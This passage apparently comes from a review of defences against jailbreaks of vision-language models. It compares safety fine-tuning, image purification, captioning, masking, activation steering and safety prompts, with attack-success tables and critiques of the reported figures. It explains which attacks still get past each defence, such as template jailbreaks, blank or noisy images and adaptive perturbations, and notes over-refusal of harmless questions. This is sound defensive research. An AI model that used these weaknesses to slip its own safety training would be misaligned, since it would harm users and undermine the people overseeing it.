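The content of the pictures, or of the answers about them, mattered more. When the researchers had each of four language models write the image prompts and answers, the ASR after training on 60 images ranged from 12.0% to 28.8%. The pictures and text varied together, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

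The same paper reports newer results for VLGuard on Qwen3-VL-8B, a 2025 model. Training on VLGuard lowered the attack success rate from 32.4% to 3.8% on FigStep and from 38.6% to 10.8% on MM-SafetyBench. On SPA-VL, where the harm often lies in how the question relates to the picture, the rate fell only from 45.3% to 28.5%. The VLGuard-trained model also refused 9.0% of harmless questions, compared with 2.6% for the model trained on threatening pictures. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* also finds that such training fails on difficult cases and balances safety and helpfulness poorly, and attributes both weaknesses to a lack of reasoning about what images show.

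### Training against attacks on image and text

VLGuard and Robust-VLGuard use examples prepared in advance. Adversarial training creates new ones as the model learns. An attack step looks for changes to the input that weaken refusals, and an update step trains the model to refuse despite them. E²AT, a joint form of this training, changes both the picture and the text. Its basic loss is

−log P(refusal | changed image, changed text) − log P(normal answer | ordinary image, ordinary text)

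The first loss falls as the model becomes more likely to refuse the attacks, and the second preserves ordinary answers. Moving averages of the two losses set their relative weights. The training updates the projector and the language backbone, using 520 harmful questions with optimised perturbations on ImageNet photographs. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* proposes SafeMLLM, which also trains a model against adversarial noise.

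On JailBreakV-28K, the ASR in per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B was as follows. The last column covers attacks with images that match the request.

| Training | Template | Persuasion | Logic | FigStep | Matching images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 25 | 64 | 36 | 32 |
| VLGuard | 50 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| E²AT | 8 | 1 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

VLGuard's refusals held with blank and noisy images but often failed against strong jailbreak texts. Template texts make up about 92% of the benchmark's text-transfer cases. With that weighting, the attack success rate (ASR) on those cases is about 46% for VLGuard and 7% for E²AT. The unweighted averages across the five attacks are closer, at 11.2% for VLGuard and 5.4% for E²AT.

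E²AT raised LLaVA's accuracy on LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions about images, from 54.5% to 57.7%, but lowered mPLUG-Owl2's from 65.0% to 61.5%. The wording of the refusals also mattered. Training LLaVA to give one fixed refusal lowered the FigStep ASR from 18% to zero, but it reduced accuracy to 50.5% and made the model refuse legitimate requests.

A one-epoch ablation on Bunny-1.0-4B used the two kinds of attack separately in training. The template ASR was 45% after training with changes only to the text, almost the same as the 46% without any defence, but 7% after training with changes only to the images. Training on altered images seems to have helped even against jailbreaks written entirely in text, though this is one short run on one small model.

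The results for E²AT average over photographs, noise, blank images and SD images, but they still limit how high the ASR for any one type could be. Each text appears once with each image type, so an average of 8% on template texts means that no type can have an ASR much above 32%, even if every attack with the other three fails. For Bunny after the full training, the average was 1%, so the limit is about 4%, or 6% allowing for rounding.

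## Cleaning or replacing the image before the model sees it

An operator who cannot retrain a model can still change each picture before it reaches the model. Some defences clean the picture, some black out parts of it, and some replace it with words.

### Diffusion purification

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a cleaning method called DiffPure to protect image classifiers from optimised perturbations. It first adds a measured amount of Gaussian noise to the picture:

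x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x is the incoming picture, ε is fresh Gaussian noise of the same size, and t is the number of noise steps. The value ᾱ_t sets the mix of picture and noise, and it falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step and passes on the result.

Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1, ᾱ_t is 0.9, and an attacker has shifted each pixel by up to 0.1. Applying the formula shrinks the shift to at most about 0.095 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32, which hides the attacker's pattern. The diffusion model then rebuilds the picture using what it learned from ordinary images, which don't contain such patterns. Large shapes survive because the noise averages out over many pixels.

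Nie and colleagues prove that perturbed and clean pictures become steadily more alike, statistically, as the noise increases. But the same mathematics applies to any two sets of pictures, so noise also erases the difference between a 3 and an 8 on a photographed receipt. A further result limits the distance between the purified picture x̂ and the clean original x₀. If δ is the perturbation, then with high probability

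‖x̂ − x₀‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

where γ grows with t, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Without added noise only ‖δ‖ remains, and every further step raises the limit.

*CoDefend* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical work of this kind as evidence that purification can leave a picture further from the original than the attack did. But the formula gives only an upper limit, so the true distance may be smaller. Wang and colleagues, who built Robust-VLGuard, measured the difference from the original for a perturbation of up to 16/255 of the pixel range. The standard deviation of that difference was about 0.040 before purification, 0.029 after 50 steps and 0.08 after 500, so light purification brought the picture closer to the original and heavy purification moved it further away. *NADD* (2026) still describes this trade-off as a limit on purification against stronger attacks.

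### What purification leaves behind

The next table shows results for purification without any safety training on MiniGPT-4, a 2023 model. ASR is again the percentage of toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts. The clean photograph gave an ASR of 34.8%.

| Image | Not purified | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 30/255 | 44.1 | 44.3 | not given | not given |
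| Perturbation, 16/255 | 53.6 | 45.0 | 37.6 | 37.7 |
| Perturbation, 32/255 | 59.4 | 45.5 | 43.8 | 42.3 |
| Perturbation, 64/255 | 67.2 | 44.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 |

For the weakest perturbation, 100 steps brought the attack success rate (ASR) to within three percentage points of the clean photograph's. For the stronger perturbations, the ASR stayed between 42% and 46%, about the same as with random noise.

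To explain this, Wang and colleagues subtracted the clean original from the purified picture and measured the kurtosis of the residue. Kurtosis reflects how common extreme values are and equals 3 for Gaussian noise. The kurtosis was between 1.6 and 1.9 before purification and between 2.7 and 3.8 after 50 steps. Purification had turned the computed pattern into something close to random noise, and random noise alone makes MiniGPT-4 more toxic.

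Purification did not help with the image that already had random noise. A plausible reason is that the diffusion model is set up to remove only the noise added in the first step, so some of the earlier noise remains. More steps might remove it, but the published results for noisy images cover only 50 steps.

### Pairing purification with a noise-trained model

If purification leaves noise in an image, the model that receives it should tolerate noise. DiffPure-VLM therefore sends purified images to a model trained on Robust-VLGuard. The table shows the ASR before and after 50 steps of purification, for perturbations of 32/255.

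| Safety training | InternVL2-8B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MiniGPT-4-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 → 53.1 | 66.0 → 58.5 | 59.4 → 45.5 |
| VLGuard | 72.3 → 35.7 | 70.4 → 51.1 | 67.6 → 45.0 |
| Robust-VLGuard | 70.6 → 33.4 | 62.5 → 43.9 | 53.7 → 13.6 |

Safety training alone gave little protection against these perturbations, and it raised the ASR on InternVL2. The full combination had the lowest ASR on all three models. It is less clear that noise training makes purification itself more effective. On InternVL2 and LLaVA, purification lowered the ASR by almost the same amount after either kind of training. On MiniGPT-4, it lowered the ASR by 40 points with noise training and 23 points without it.

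The number of steps should depend on the size of the attack's perturbation. At 16/255, 50 steps were enough to return each noise-trained model to its rate on clean pictures. At 64/255, 50 steps were too few for InternVL2 and MiniGPT-4. Wang and colleagues recommend 100 as a compromise.

They also compared purification with JailGuard, which alters the input in several ways and checks whether the model's answers differ. On the noise-trained LLaVA, the ASR was 48.9% with JailGuard and 43.9% with purification. On the VLGuard-trained version, the rates were 52.1% and 51.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. JailGuard also has to run the model several times per request.

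The noise-trained models kept most of their MM-Vet scores, but those scores were measured on unpurified images. The purifier works at 256 by 256 pixels, while LLaVA-1.5 accepts 336 by 336, so purification probably degrades small print and other fine detail.

### Blank and generated images

Wang and colleagues did not test purification on blank or generated images, so what follows is inference. A blank image has no pattern to remove, so purification would leave it nearly blank. On models like LLaVA-1.5, where including any image seems to weaken refusals, purifying a blank image should therefore make no difference.

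A clear generated picture of something harmful should also survive, because purification is meant to preserve the broad shapes that make it harmful. Large written words should survive too, but smaller ones might become unreadable, and that alone could lower the ASR. Art styles are harder to predict because the purifier learned from ImageNet, which is mostly photographs, and might redraw part of a sketch or painting.

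### Cleaning the text as well

*BlueSuffix* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines image purification with two changes to the text. A language model rewrites the request in more detail while keeping its meaning, and a small model, GPT-2, adds a short suffix. The researchers trained GPT-2 by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the VLM's answer was harmless and 0 when it was harmful. The table gives the ASR in per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B under five attacks.

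| Attack | What it alters | No defence | Purified image only | BlueSuffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAA | Image | 57.5 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| ImgJP | Image | 75.0 | 45.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | Text | 60.0 | 59.0 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | Text | 80.0 | 80.0 | 0.0 |
| BAP | Both | 61.0 | 32.5 | 4.7 |

Purifying the image had almost no effect on the text attacks, but removing it from the full system raised the attack success rate under BAP from 4.7% to 15.4%. On Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a hosted model from 2024, purification alone lowered BAP's success rate from about 41% to below 3%.

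Zhao and colleagues also ran BAP again on prompts that BlueSuffix had already cleaned, and the attack success rate rose only to 5.6%. This test is milder than Nie and colleagues' test of DiffPure, in which the attacker optimises the perturbation through the purifier.

The zeros for text attacks did not carry over to JailBreakV-28K. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, the paper behind E²AT, measured the ASR without a defence and with BlueSuffix:

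| Attack | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Bunny-1.0-4B | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template texts | 69 → 65 | 46 → 41 | 69 → 65 |
| Persuasion texts | 25 → 5 | 7 → 3 | 26 → 6 |
| Logic texts | 64 → 21 | 23 → 11 | 59 → 20 |
| FigStep | 36 → 6 | 42 → 8 | 32 → 16 |
| Matching images | 32 → 4 | 15 → 3 | 31 → 6 |

With BlueSuffix, the ASR ranged from 3% to 65% across the three text families. Template texts dominate the benchmark, so on LLaVA the defence lowered the overall text-transfer rate only from about 66% to 60%. Lu and colleagues blame the rewriting step, which sometimes fails to produce a suitable text. The instruction to preserve the meaning may also weaken the defence, because a faithful rewrite of a jailbreak template could keep the part that makes it work.

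As with E²AT, the text-transfer figures are averages over the four image types. The 5% average for persuasion texts on LLaVA means that no single type's rate can be much above 20%, but the average for template texts is too high to put a limit on any single type. BlueSuffix did well against the matching images, which include generated ones, but the test doesn't separate the purifier's effect from the effects of the rewriting and the suffix.

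Zhao and colleagues found little loss of utility. The share of harmless prompts that LLaVA answered properly fell from 81.6% to 78.0%. However, they took those prompts from a text-only dataset and attached pictures, so losing image detail would hardly affect the results. Lu and colleagues tested the three models on LLaVA-Bench, whose questions are about the pictures, and measured losses of 5.0 to 5.4 points.

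### Replacing the image with a caption

LLaVA-1.5 is far safer with a caption than with the photograph itself. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, turned that difference into a defence called ECSO. It has four steps:

1. The VLM answers the request as usual, with the image.
2. The same VLM judges whether its answer is harmful. If not, the user receives it.
3. If the answer is harmful, the VLM writes a caption that covers what the request asks about.
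4. The VLM answers again from the caption alone, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

The second step relies on models being better at recognising harmful answers than at avoiding them. Given 1,000 of its own answers, half of them unsafe, LLaVA-1.5-7B classified more than 95% correctly. The table shows the percentage of the model's answers that were harmful, as judged by GPT-4 with a manual check. The first three rows cover eight scenarios from MM-SafetyBench, and the last covers VLSafe.

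| Image | No defence | ECSO |
|---|---|---|
| SD | 15.0 | 4.6 |
| Typographic | 51.9 | 9.7 |
| SD and typographic combined | 51.2 | 13.6 |
| Harmless photograph | 79.5 | 8.2 |

The paper lists much worse averages without the defence for typographic and combined images. The values above are averages of its figures for each scenario, and they match the improvements it reports.

Removing the image, which Gou and colleagues regard as the key to ECSO, seems to have made only a small difference on VLSafe. When they kept the photograph next to the caption in the fourth step, harmful answers rose only from 8.2% to 14.4%, still far below 79.5%. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from the caption, the second attempt or the instruction to be harmless. Keeping the image did more damage on MM-SafetyBench, where the picture contains the harmful part of the request.

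ECSO was not tested on blank or noisy images in these tests, but it should work better than purification on blank ones. A caption of a white square contains almost nothing, so the second attempt is close to a text-only request, which LLaVA-1.5 usually refuses. With noise, the model might describe a scene that isn't there. ECSO turns a clear generated picture into a plain description that the language backbone can recognise as harmful, and the SD results support this.

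The underlying model's own safety limits how well ECSO works. LLaVA gave harmful answers to more than half of the malware questions when they were presented as plain text, although the instruction in the fourth step made the rate much lower. ECSO also leaves jailbreak text unchanged, since it converts only the image to a caption. On GPT-4o, Jia and colleagues found that ECSO lowered the success rate of MML, which disguises the request, from 56.6% to 27.5%, but lowered FigStep's only from 9.7% to 8.3%.

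The defence has little effect on ordinary use. LLaVA wrongly flagged its answers to 0.46% of MM-Vet questions, and Qwen-VL-Chat did so for 4.59%. After a false alarm, the model answers from the caption instead of refusing. LLaVA's MM-Vet score was 30.6 with the defence and 30.5 without it.

### Masking part of the image

*AMIA* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2025) divides the image into 16 patches, uses an encoder to compare each with the request, and blacks out the three least related. This breaks up an optimised perturbation while leaving what the user asked about visible. It then instructs the VLM to state the intention behind the request before answering. The table shows the ASR in per cent for Qwen2-VL-7B, a 2024 model. The safety prompt is a simple reminder to answer responsibly.

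| Image | No defence | Safety prompt | ECSO | AMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD and typographic combined | 68.6 | 53.2 | 65.5 | 57.8 |
| Typographic (FigStep) | 28.0 | 1.8 | 20.2 | 0.0 |
| Optimised, HarmBench requests | 52.0 | 51.1 | 36.5 | 7.1 |
| Optimised, AdvBench requests | 61.2 | 28.6 | 20.3 | 0.0 |

AMIA was weakest on the combined images, where the plain safety prompt did better. ECSO helped much less with these images than in its original tests. Part of the reason may be the scoring, which covers all 13 scenarios of MM-SafetyBench and counts any answer without a clear refusal as a successful attack.

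In an ablation on LLaVA-1.5-13B, the instruction reduced the ASR more than the mask did. On the HarmBench requests, the ASR was 59.6% without a defence, 39.9% with the mask alone, 21.5% with the instruction alone and 10.5% with both. Masking three random patches worked almost as well as masking chosen ones, with an ASR of 41.4%. Choosing the patches mainly protects utility. Accuracy on MMVP, a test of visual details, was 64.3% without a defence, 62.7% with chosen patches and 59.3% with random ones.

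None of these tests used blank or randomly noisy images. The mask should do little for either, because masking a blank white canvas still leaves an image of black squares, and no patch of pure noise relates to the request more than another. With a generated picture that matches the request, the mask leaves visible the patches most closely related to the text, which are likely to show the harmful content. Any protection for these three types of image would probably have to come from the instruction.

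## Correcting the model's internal representations

A blank image can weaken a model's refusals even though it contains little to clean or mask, apparently because it shifts the model's activations. Several defences therefore correct the activations instead of the image. Some undo the shift that the image causes, while others steer the activations towards refusal when a request is harmful.

### CMRM

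CMRM is the defence that Liu, Shang and colleagues built on their representation-shift account. It uses the hidden state of the last input token in three versions of the request: h_o with the real image, h_t with text alone, and h_c with a meaningless image. The corrected state is

h\* = h_o + α(h_t − h_c)

The bracket reverses the displacement that the meaningless image causes, and α sets how much of it to reverse.

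Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, the tendency to refuse and the amount of information about the picture. Let the state be (4, 0) with text alone, (1, 1) with a meaningless image and (1, 3) with a photograph. With α = 1, the corrected state is

h\* = (1, 3) + (4, 0) − (1, 1) = (4, 2)

The tendency to refuse returns to its text-only value, and most of the information about the photograph remains. In a real model, no single number represents refusal.

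The paper defines the correction vector as h_t − h_c but then subtracts it from h_o instead of adding it. In the example, this sign error would give (−2, 4), a state even further from refusal. The error appears in both the 2024 preprint by Liu, Shang and colleagues and the version published at the ACL conference in 2025. It is probably only a misprint, because the surrounding text describes adding the vector and the plots show corrected states moving towards the text-only ones.

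CMRM has two variants. The per-sample variant computes h_t − h_c for each request, so the model must process it two more times. The dataset-level variant collects these differences from a set of example requests and uses PCA to reduce them to one direction per layer, used for all requests. Standard PCA subtracts the average before finding the direction of greatest variation, so it could miss the displacement that all requests share. It also doesn't determine the correction's sign or size, and the paper doesn't explain how they were set.

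The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on VLSafe.

| Model | Correction | Photograph | Blank | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 61.5 | 56.9 | 57.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Dataset-level | 5.4 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Per-sample | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 31.8 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Dataset-level | 5.0 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Per-sample | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
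| ShareGPT4V | None | 57.1 | 52.4 | 55.3 |
| ShareGPT4V | Dataset-level | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| ShareGPT4V | Per-sample | 1.5 | 5.5 | 7.0 |

Both variants removed most unsafe answers with every image type. The paper describes the per-sample variant as consistently better, but on ShareGPT4V that variant did clearly worse with blank and noisy images.

On the JailbreakLLMs prompts, CMRM's per-sample variant lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate to between 4.2% and 4.9%. This is well below the 12.7% for text alone, so CMRM must do more than undo the effect of the image, possibly because it corrects every layer. Each layer builds on the previous layer's output, so the corrections may add up to more than the original displacement.

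Some of the safe answers may also be confused. In the paper's example of a harmful request about skiing, the per-sample variant with α = 1 made LLaVA reply that it wasn't sure what the user meant. The judge would probably count an answer like this as safe.

### Whether the blank-image test is independent

Neither version of the paper specifies the meaningless image, but it was probably blank, since the researchers describe their blank test image as carrying no meaning. If so, the blank-image test closely resembles CMRM's calibration. When a user attaches the same blank image that supplied h_c, h_o equals h_c, and with α = 1 the formula returns h_t. A low unsafe rate then mostly shows that the model refuses the request as plain text.

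The results with photographs are better evidence, because CMRM did not need those photographs to estimate the displacement. But VLSafe's requests don't depend on their photographs, so the photographs may affect the model much as a blank image does. A harder test would use pictures that convey part of the harmful request.

Liu, Shang and colleagues tested whether the correction carries over to other requests. When they estimated the dataset-level direction from VLSafe alone, LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on JailbreakLLMs was between 4.6% and 8.7%. They used the same three image types as before, so this result doesn't show whether the correction carries over to new kinds of image.

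### Removing only the part linked to jailbreaks

In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) report that adding a blank image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate by 28 percentage points on HADES, a set of 750 harmful requests. They argue that the model still recognises the harm but no longer refuses. Consistent with this, Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that a blank image made LLaVA-1.5-7B Clean refuse less without making it worse at separating harmful from harmless requests.

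Part of their evidence is that harmful answers often contain safety warnings, but they detect these warnings by phrases such as "it is essential to", which also occur in ordinary instructions. In their own example, that phrase introduces a harmful step. The hidden states are better evidence, because in the middle and deep layers a simple classifier could almost perfectly separate harmless requests, harmful requests the model refused and harmful requests it answered.

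Their defence, JRS-Rem, removes only the part of the shift that leads towards a harmful answer. The researchers average the states of 50 refused requests and of 50 answered ones, and take the direction d from the first average to the second, scaled to length 1. For a new request, they compute

s = (h_o − h_t) · d

If s is more than 0.2 times the length of the whole shift, they replace h_o with h_o − s·d. In the two-number example, the shift is (1, 3) − (4, 0) = (−3, 3). If d is (−1, 0), then s is 3, about 0.71 times the length of the shift. The corrected state is (4, 3), which restores the tendency to refuse and keeps all the information about the photograph.

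The researchers also re-tested the per-sample version of CMRM with a blank reference image. The table shows the ASR in per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The text prompt states the harmful request in full, so the image only accompanies it.

| Requests | Image | No defence | CMRM | JRS-Rem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES | SD | 77.3 | 73.8 | 12.2 |
| HADES | Typographic | 73.7 | 71.4 | 9.4 |
| MM-SafetyBench | SD | 80.6 | 49.2 | 12.6 |
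| MM-SafetyBench | Typographic | 79.6 | 47.0 | 8.0 |
| RedTeam2K | SD | 39.3 | 46.2 | 19.0 |
| RedTeam2K | Typographic | 37.6 | 47.5 | 18.4 |

CMRM hardly helped on HADES and made the model less safe on RedTeam2K. It did better on ShareGPT4V, where it lowered the ASR on MM-SafetyBench's combined images from 73.1% to 12.3%. A correction estimated from a blank image may not account for how a related picture affects LLaVA, but differences in implementation could also explain the weak results. In the re-test, CMRM also made LLaVA's ordinary answers much worse, lowering its MM-Vet score from 32.1 to 15.3 and its ScienceQA accuracy from 64.0% to 45.2%. In the original paper, Liu, Shang and colleagues measured a fall of only two points on ScienceQA.

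JRS-Rem's direction came from HADES, and the method reduced the attack success rate (ASR) least on RedTeam2K, where the undefended ASR was also lowest. It also lowered ASR on newer models, from 14.9% to 2.8% on Qwen2-VL-7B with combined images from HADES. The researchers report reductions on Qwen3-VL-8B, a 2025 model, too.

The main comparison has no blank or noisy images. A separate analysis mixed noise into SD images at four strengths, up to pure noise. As more of the picture became visible, both the jailbreak-related shift and the attack success rate rose. A blank or noisy image may therefore cause a smaller shift than a clear picture. If that shift is below the threshold, JRS-Rem will not remove it.

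HADES also has five SD images for each request. Wei and colleagues ranked these by their CLIP similarity to the text and found that more similar images produced a larger shift and a higher ASR. All five images are generated and the text is the same, so this is further evidence that an image's relatedness to the request matters apart from its origin.

Both corrections use the text-only state as their reference, so they may fail when a jailbreak text already works without an image. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that JRS-Rem does not defend against text-only jailbreaks. Some models, such as Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, become stricter when given an image, and CMRM could make them refuse less by undoing that shift. JRS-Rem is less likely to do this because it acts only on shifts towards a harmful answer.

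### Strengthening the signal for refusal

VLM-Guard, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, estimates a safety direction from pairs of text requests that are similar in wording but differ in harmfulness, rather than measuring the displacement caused by an image. It subtracts the hidden states of 64 harmless requests from those of 64 harmful ones, then uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions, V, along which the two groups differ.

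The paper describes projecting the hidden state h onto the space at right angles to V:

h′ = h − hVᵀV

This removes the part of the state that separates harmful from harmless requests. If h is (2, 3) and V is (1, 0), h′ is (0, 3). The equation for the final intervention does something else:

h\* = h + α · g · hVᵀV

Here g is 1 if the model's state leans towards the harmful side and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.5, (2, 3) becomes (3, 3), so the method strengthens the harmfulness signal. This should make the model refuse more often, whereas removing the signal might make harmful requests harder to recognise.

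The table shows the ASR for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each cell covers 100 requests.

| Input | No defence | VLM-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | 15 | 4 |
| Harmful text, blank image | 34 | 6 |
| Jailbreak text | 42 | 6 |
| Jailbreak text, blank image | 46 | 7 |
| Harmful request that needs its image | 72 | 6 |

Unlike CMRM, VLM-Guard takes its direction entirely from text, so the blank-image test doesn't repeat its calibration. The ASR also fell sharply without an image, as expected of a method that strengthens refusals in general. The researchers did not test noise. They measured answer quality only by perplexity, an estimate of how fluent the text is, so a fluent refusal of a harmless question would score well.

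### Reducing the weight of visual tokens

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, change how much each visual token counts. Their method, DTR, gives each token a weight w between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

f(w) · d + λ‖f(1) − f(w)‖

where f(w) is the last token's activation with those weights, f(1) is the activation with all weights at 1, and d points from harmful to harmless requests. The first term moves the activation towards the harmful side, where the model tends to refuse. The second penalises large changes, and λ sets the balance. Four optimisation steps are usually enough, because harmful requests with jailbreak images move quickly in this direction while ordinary ones hardly move. DTR can also drop the tokens with the lowest weights.

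DTR calculates d from 32 harmful and 32 harmless text prompts, so its calibration does not favour any kind of image. The table shows the ASR in per cent before and after DTR on two versions of LLaVA, as judged by GPT-4o. The paper calls one group of JailBreakV-28K images "style", which presumably means the benchmark's SD images.

| Benchmark | Image | Vicuna backbone | Llama 2 backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
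| MM-SafetyBench | SD | 71.3 → 6.4 | 70.0 → 3.6 |
| MM-SafetyBench | Typographic | 75.5 → 5.5 | 72.7 → 3.6 |
| MM-SafetyBench | Combined | 78.2 → 9.1 | 74.5 → 10.0 |
| JailBreakV-28K | "Style" | 61.7 → 6.4 | 34.0 → 6.4 |
| JailBreakV-28K | Noise | 56.5 → 15.2 | 10.6 → 2.2 |
| JailBreakV-28K | Photograph | 55.3 → 6.4 | 21.3 → 4.3 |
| JailBreakV-28K | Blank | 47.3 → 7.3 | 27.7 → 3.6 |

DTR worked with every image type. Noise had the highest remaining ASR on the Vicuna version, but the JailBreakV-28K percentages are consistent with only about 46 to 55 inputs per type. At that size, the gap between noise and photographs is about four inputs, which could be chance. The groups also seem to differ in size, so they can't all contain the same texts. Comparisons between image types are therefore less reliable than in the full benchmark.

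Jiang and colleagues attribute the 47.3% with blank images to the shift those images cause. But their test has no text-only condition, and the benchmark's jailbreak texts often work without a picture. Reducing the influence of a blank image is therefore unlikely to explain the fall to 7.3%. The optimisation may find combinations of visual tokens that push the model towards refusal, or it may disrupt the answers enough to make them useless.

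### Training the correction into the weights

*MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) introduces MMAligner, a method that makes the correction permanent. The researchers first find a direction, d, in one layer's hidden states that points from harmless text requests to harmful ones the model refuses. They then take harmless requests with images and push their hidden states along d until the model refuses. The refusal boundary, τ, is the median push needed across 20 requests.

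A control experiment supports the idea that the refusal mechanism still works when an image is present. Pushing harmless inputs along the direction d by τ made four models refuse 68% to 92% of them. The models refused at most 8% after a push of the same size in the opposite direction, and at most 18% after one at right angles to d.

For a harmful request with an image, let e be its hidden state and μ the average state of harmless requests with images. The distance past the boundary is

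δ = (e − μ) · d − τ

Training penalises negative values of δ, where the request has not reached the boundary, and large positive values, which could damage the answers. Other loss terms keep the states of harmless inputs close to their original values. The training uses LoRA and 200 pairs of requests from MM-SafetyBench.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused. The last three columns cover template jailbreaks from a small version of JailBreakV-28K.

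| Model | MM-SafetyBench, no defence | CMRM | MMAligner | Templates, no defence | CMRM | MMAligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.4 | 37.6 | 100.0 | 28.3 | 64.4 | 90.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 29.2 | 74.5 | 99.2 | 31.6 | 65.5 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.5 | 73.1 | 100.0 | 81.9 | 97.7 | 98.9 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 61.3 | 63.5 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 75.1 | 100.0 |

The comparison is not a fair test of CMRM as its developers designed it. Zhang, Li and colleagues corrected one layer instead of all of them, set α to 2.0 and estimated the shift from MM-SafetyBench pictures. Liu, Shang and colleagues had found that correcting fewer layers weakened the defence and that α = 2.0 damaged the answers. The high α may also explain why Llama-3.2-Vision refused fewer template jailbreaks with CMRM, since Llama Guard judged slightly more of its answers to them harmless than before.

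The refusal rates themselves are also in doubt. Elsewhere in the paper, undefended LLaVA refuses 0.62% of 972 requests from MM-SafetyBench, or about six. The table's 25.4% covers 772 of those requests, or about 196 refusals. The two figures can't both be right under the same settings, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The judge's instructions also count an answer as a refusal if it only describes the picture, so "100% refused" can include answers that don't explicitly refuse. MMAligner's advantage is too large for this to explain all of it.

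The paper doesn't report separate results for blank, noisy or photographic images, but the average refusal rates for templates on Qwen2.5-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision are high enough that any weakness to one type would have to be small.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works. An attack that optimised the image to move the hidden state back across the boundary succeeded on at most 5% of inputs for each model. An attack that changed the activations directly succeeded on up to 30%, but it requires control of the running model. All the percentages are multiples of five, which suggests they tested only 20 inputs per model. One success in 20 is consistent with a true rate above 20%. The image attack ran for only ten steps, so a longer search might succeed more often.

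### Utility and access

All five methods need access to the model's internals, but only MMAligner changes the weights.

| Method | What it needs to do | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CMRM | Read and change activations | LLaVA-Bench 79.2 → 77.3 in the original paper; MM-Vet 32.1 → 15.3 in the re-test |
| JRS-Rem | Read and change activations | MM-Vet 32.1 → 31.6 |
| VLM-Guard | Read and change activations | Fluency measured, accuracy not |
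| DTR | Compute gradients and change token weights | MM-Vet recognition unchanged at 50.3; mathematics 29.2 → 23.8 |
| MMAligner | Retrain part of the model | MMBench about 1% lower on average |

DTR also lowered the MM-Vet score for reading text in images from 33.4 to 30.6, so it may be a poor choice for documents and charts. It raised the average time per harmless question from 3.65 to 4.01 seconds. MMAligner adds no delay after training, and with it all four models refused fewer than 4% of harmless requests.

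Hosted models from 2026 may still have the weakness that these methods address. In tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini refused 83.0% of harmful requests written as text but 57.0% of the versions that put part of the request in an image. Gemini 3 Flash's refusals fell from 69.0% to 46.9%. The researchers used two models to check that both versions had the same meaning, but according to their listed instructions, these models saw only the text of the image version. Some of the fall could therefore come from images that did not convey the request clearly.

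## Safety prompts and safety-guided decoding

A safety prompt such as AdaShield is extra text added to the request, so unlike activation correction, it does not require access to the model's internals and also works with hosted models. CoCA and Immune need the model's token scores because they change which token it chooses next. All three methods leave the image and the weights unchanged.

### AdaShield's instruction to inspect the image

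AdaShield, a 2024 method, tells the model to check the image for text or objects that suggest something harmful and not to act on them. It then asks the model to consider the image and the request together and answer "I am sorry" if the content is unethical, illegal or dangerous.

The static version always uses the same instruction. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) describes an adaptive version, in which a second language model rewrites the instruction using a small set of malicious examples. This produces a pool of instructions, and the software picks the most suitable one for each input.

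*MMJ-Bench* (2024) tested AdaShield only on attacks with harmful content in the image, since the method was designed for these. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent on MM-SafetyBench.

| Model | No defence | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 27.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 34.5 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Qwen-VL | 27.0 | 6.0 | 1.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 10.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
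| MiniGPT-4-7B | 12.5 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 21.5 | 5.5 | 5.1 |

Both versions worked well, but these images show what the request is about, so the model has something to find when it follows the instruction. A blank or noisy image contains no harmful text or objects, so a model that follows the first part of the instruction would find nothing wrong and might go on to answer the jailbreak text. According to *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), the adaptive version can also leave the instruction out when an input doesn't resemble the malicious examples closely enough. This may well happen with a blank image.

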